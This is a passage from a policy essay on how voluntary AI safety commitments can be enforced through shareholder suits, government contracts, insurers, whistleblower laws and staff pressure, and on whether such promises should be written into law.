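Shareholders can also sue directors on a company's behalf if the board made no real effort to monitor a central risk. A Delaware judge allowed such a claim against Boeing's board in 2021, partly because the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, and the directors' insurers later paid $237.5 million to settle it. Anthropic is a Delaware company, so its directors have the same duty to monitor central risks. If an auditor tells the Accord's board committee that a company's controls are failing and the directors do nothing,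 the committee's records would help a shareholder prove that they ignored the warning.

### Customers and insurers can set their own conditions

Customers can write a voluntary promise into their contracts, and the federal government is in a particularly strong position to enforce one. Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that bills the government while knowingly breaking an important term can owe three times the government's losses. In 2025 the defence company RTX and the buyer of one of its businesses agreed to pay $8.4 million over claims that they had not met cybersecurity requirements. An employee who reports such a fraud can receive up to 30% of what the government recovers.

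The government could write the Accord's audit into its AI contracts without waiting for Congress. So far it has relied more on informal pressure. In spring 2026 the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to its Mythos model. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* points out that the White House had no specific authority to block the model, so Anthropic could in theory have refused, though this would have further damaged an already poor relationship. A powerful customer can also push for weaker limits, as the Pentagon did earlier that year when it pressed Anthropic to drop restrictions on military uses of its models.

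An insurer can raise the price, exclude a risk or refuse cover without going to court. If a company lied in its application, the insurer may also be able to cancel the policy. In 2022 the American insurer Travelers sued a customer that had wrongly claimed to protect its systems with multi-factor authentication, and the two sides agreed to void the policy. An insurer could similarly ask F whether an independent auditor had tested its controls.

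Insurers have mostly moved away from covering AI risks. In late 2025, several large American insurers, including AIG, sought permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. No general law requires AI developers to insure against a catastrophe, so insurers have much less influence over them than over nuclear operators. Lawmakers would probably have to require such insurance before it could do much to enforce a safety promise.

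### Staff can supply evidence or leave

Employees help regulators, courts and investors hold a developer to its word because they know where to find the evidence. California's complaint against OpenAI quotes current and former employees who warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". In 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate the company's restrictive confidentiality agreements. When a case brings in more than $1 million, the SEC can pay the whistleblower 10% to 30% of the penalties, which gives employees a reason to report a developer that misleads investors.

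SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the authorities. A salesperson who learns that a safety claim is false may therefore have to rely on other whistleblower laws. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. Sharing a document with a regulator can have very different legal consequences from sharing it with a journalist, so it makes sense for employees to consult a lawyer before making a disclosure.

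Employees can also hurt a developer by leaving, though one resignation usually does little beyond attracting publicity. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, and he was back within five days. They were trying to get him reinstated, not to enforce a safety promise, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. Employees have a lot of power when nearly all of them want the same thing, but they are much more likely to disagree about whether their company should delay a profitable model.

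### Should the promises become law?

A company can avoid many of these consequences by saying less in public, which is an argument for giving promises legal force directly. Crowell & Moring point out that the Accord says only that codification may make sense "over time". Congress is already considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes many of the Accord's principles, such as internal risk management and independent evaluation.

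David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, sees the absence of a law as an advantage. CBN's *Tech Leaders Agree to 'Self-Police' AI* quotes him describing the Accord as "not something that requires new legislation from Congress". In October 2025 he had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning it was using safety fears to obtain rules that would favour it over competitors.

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei argued instead for a law, because it would bind every developer, including those that would never volunteer. In a passage quoted by Zvi, he writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he does not want compliance to protect a company from lawsuits.

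The Seoul commitments support Amodei on this point. Mistral broke its promise without penalty, and a company that signs nothing has even less to fear. But the suspicion about motives is also reasonable. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* argues that if Congress copied the Accord, its signatories would have written rules they already meet, while smaller developers would have to build the required teams from scratch.

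How much a law protects the largest developers from start-ups depends on which companies it covers. SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue from its main duties, so it gives the largest developers little such protection. A law that applied the Accord's four layers to every company "training and deploying" frontier models would be much more burdensome, because it could require a small software firm that builds on another company's model to hire an auditor.

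Anthropic's lobbying is another reason for caution. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI agrees with many of Amodei's proposals, but he says the only federal bill Anthropic has supported, an industry draft from October, would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. He suggests that someone write the strong bill Amodei describes and ask Anthropic to support or oppose it publicly. Common Dreams (2026) reports his criticism and also that two researchers at the AI Futures Project fear companies would continue dangerous work "with a stamp of approval" because regulators cannot reliably judge what a model might do.

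#### When liability makes companies promise less

Penalties can also discourage companies from making precise promises. Suppose a promise is worth $2 million a year to a developer because it attracts recruits and customers, and the developer has a 10% chance each year of breaking it by accident. A $10 million penalty has an expected cost of $1 million a year, so the promise is still worth making. If the penalty is $50 million, the expected cost rises to $5 million a year, and the developer does better by deleting the promise or replacing "will" with "aims to".

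Anthropic's less detailed framework for California may be an early sign of this. Tyler Johnston, The Midas Project's founder, told Forlini that under SB 53 it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". A company that chooses easy rules can comply fully, as governments did with their generous Kyoto targets. The audits Illinois requires do not solve this problem, because they check a company against its own framework.

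Legislators can reduce the problem by setting out what the framework must contain at a minimum, including the risks it must cover, the tests it must require and the point at which a developer must stop. They can also punish companies more heavily for concealment than for missed targets they report themselves. Offering companies immunity in exchange for modest transparency would be a poor bargain. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, proposed roughly that. OpenAI had supported the bill but later disavowed the immunity.

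A weak law could end stronger promises made in the 2023 White House commitments, which last only until regulation covers substantially the same issues. If Congress required only an annual audit, a signatory could argue that its promises on testing and security had expired. A bill could prevent this by stating that it sets a minimum and leaves existing commitments in place.
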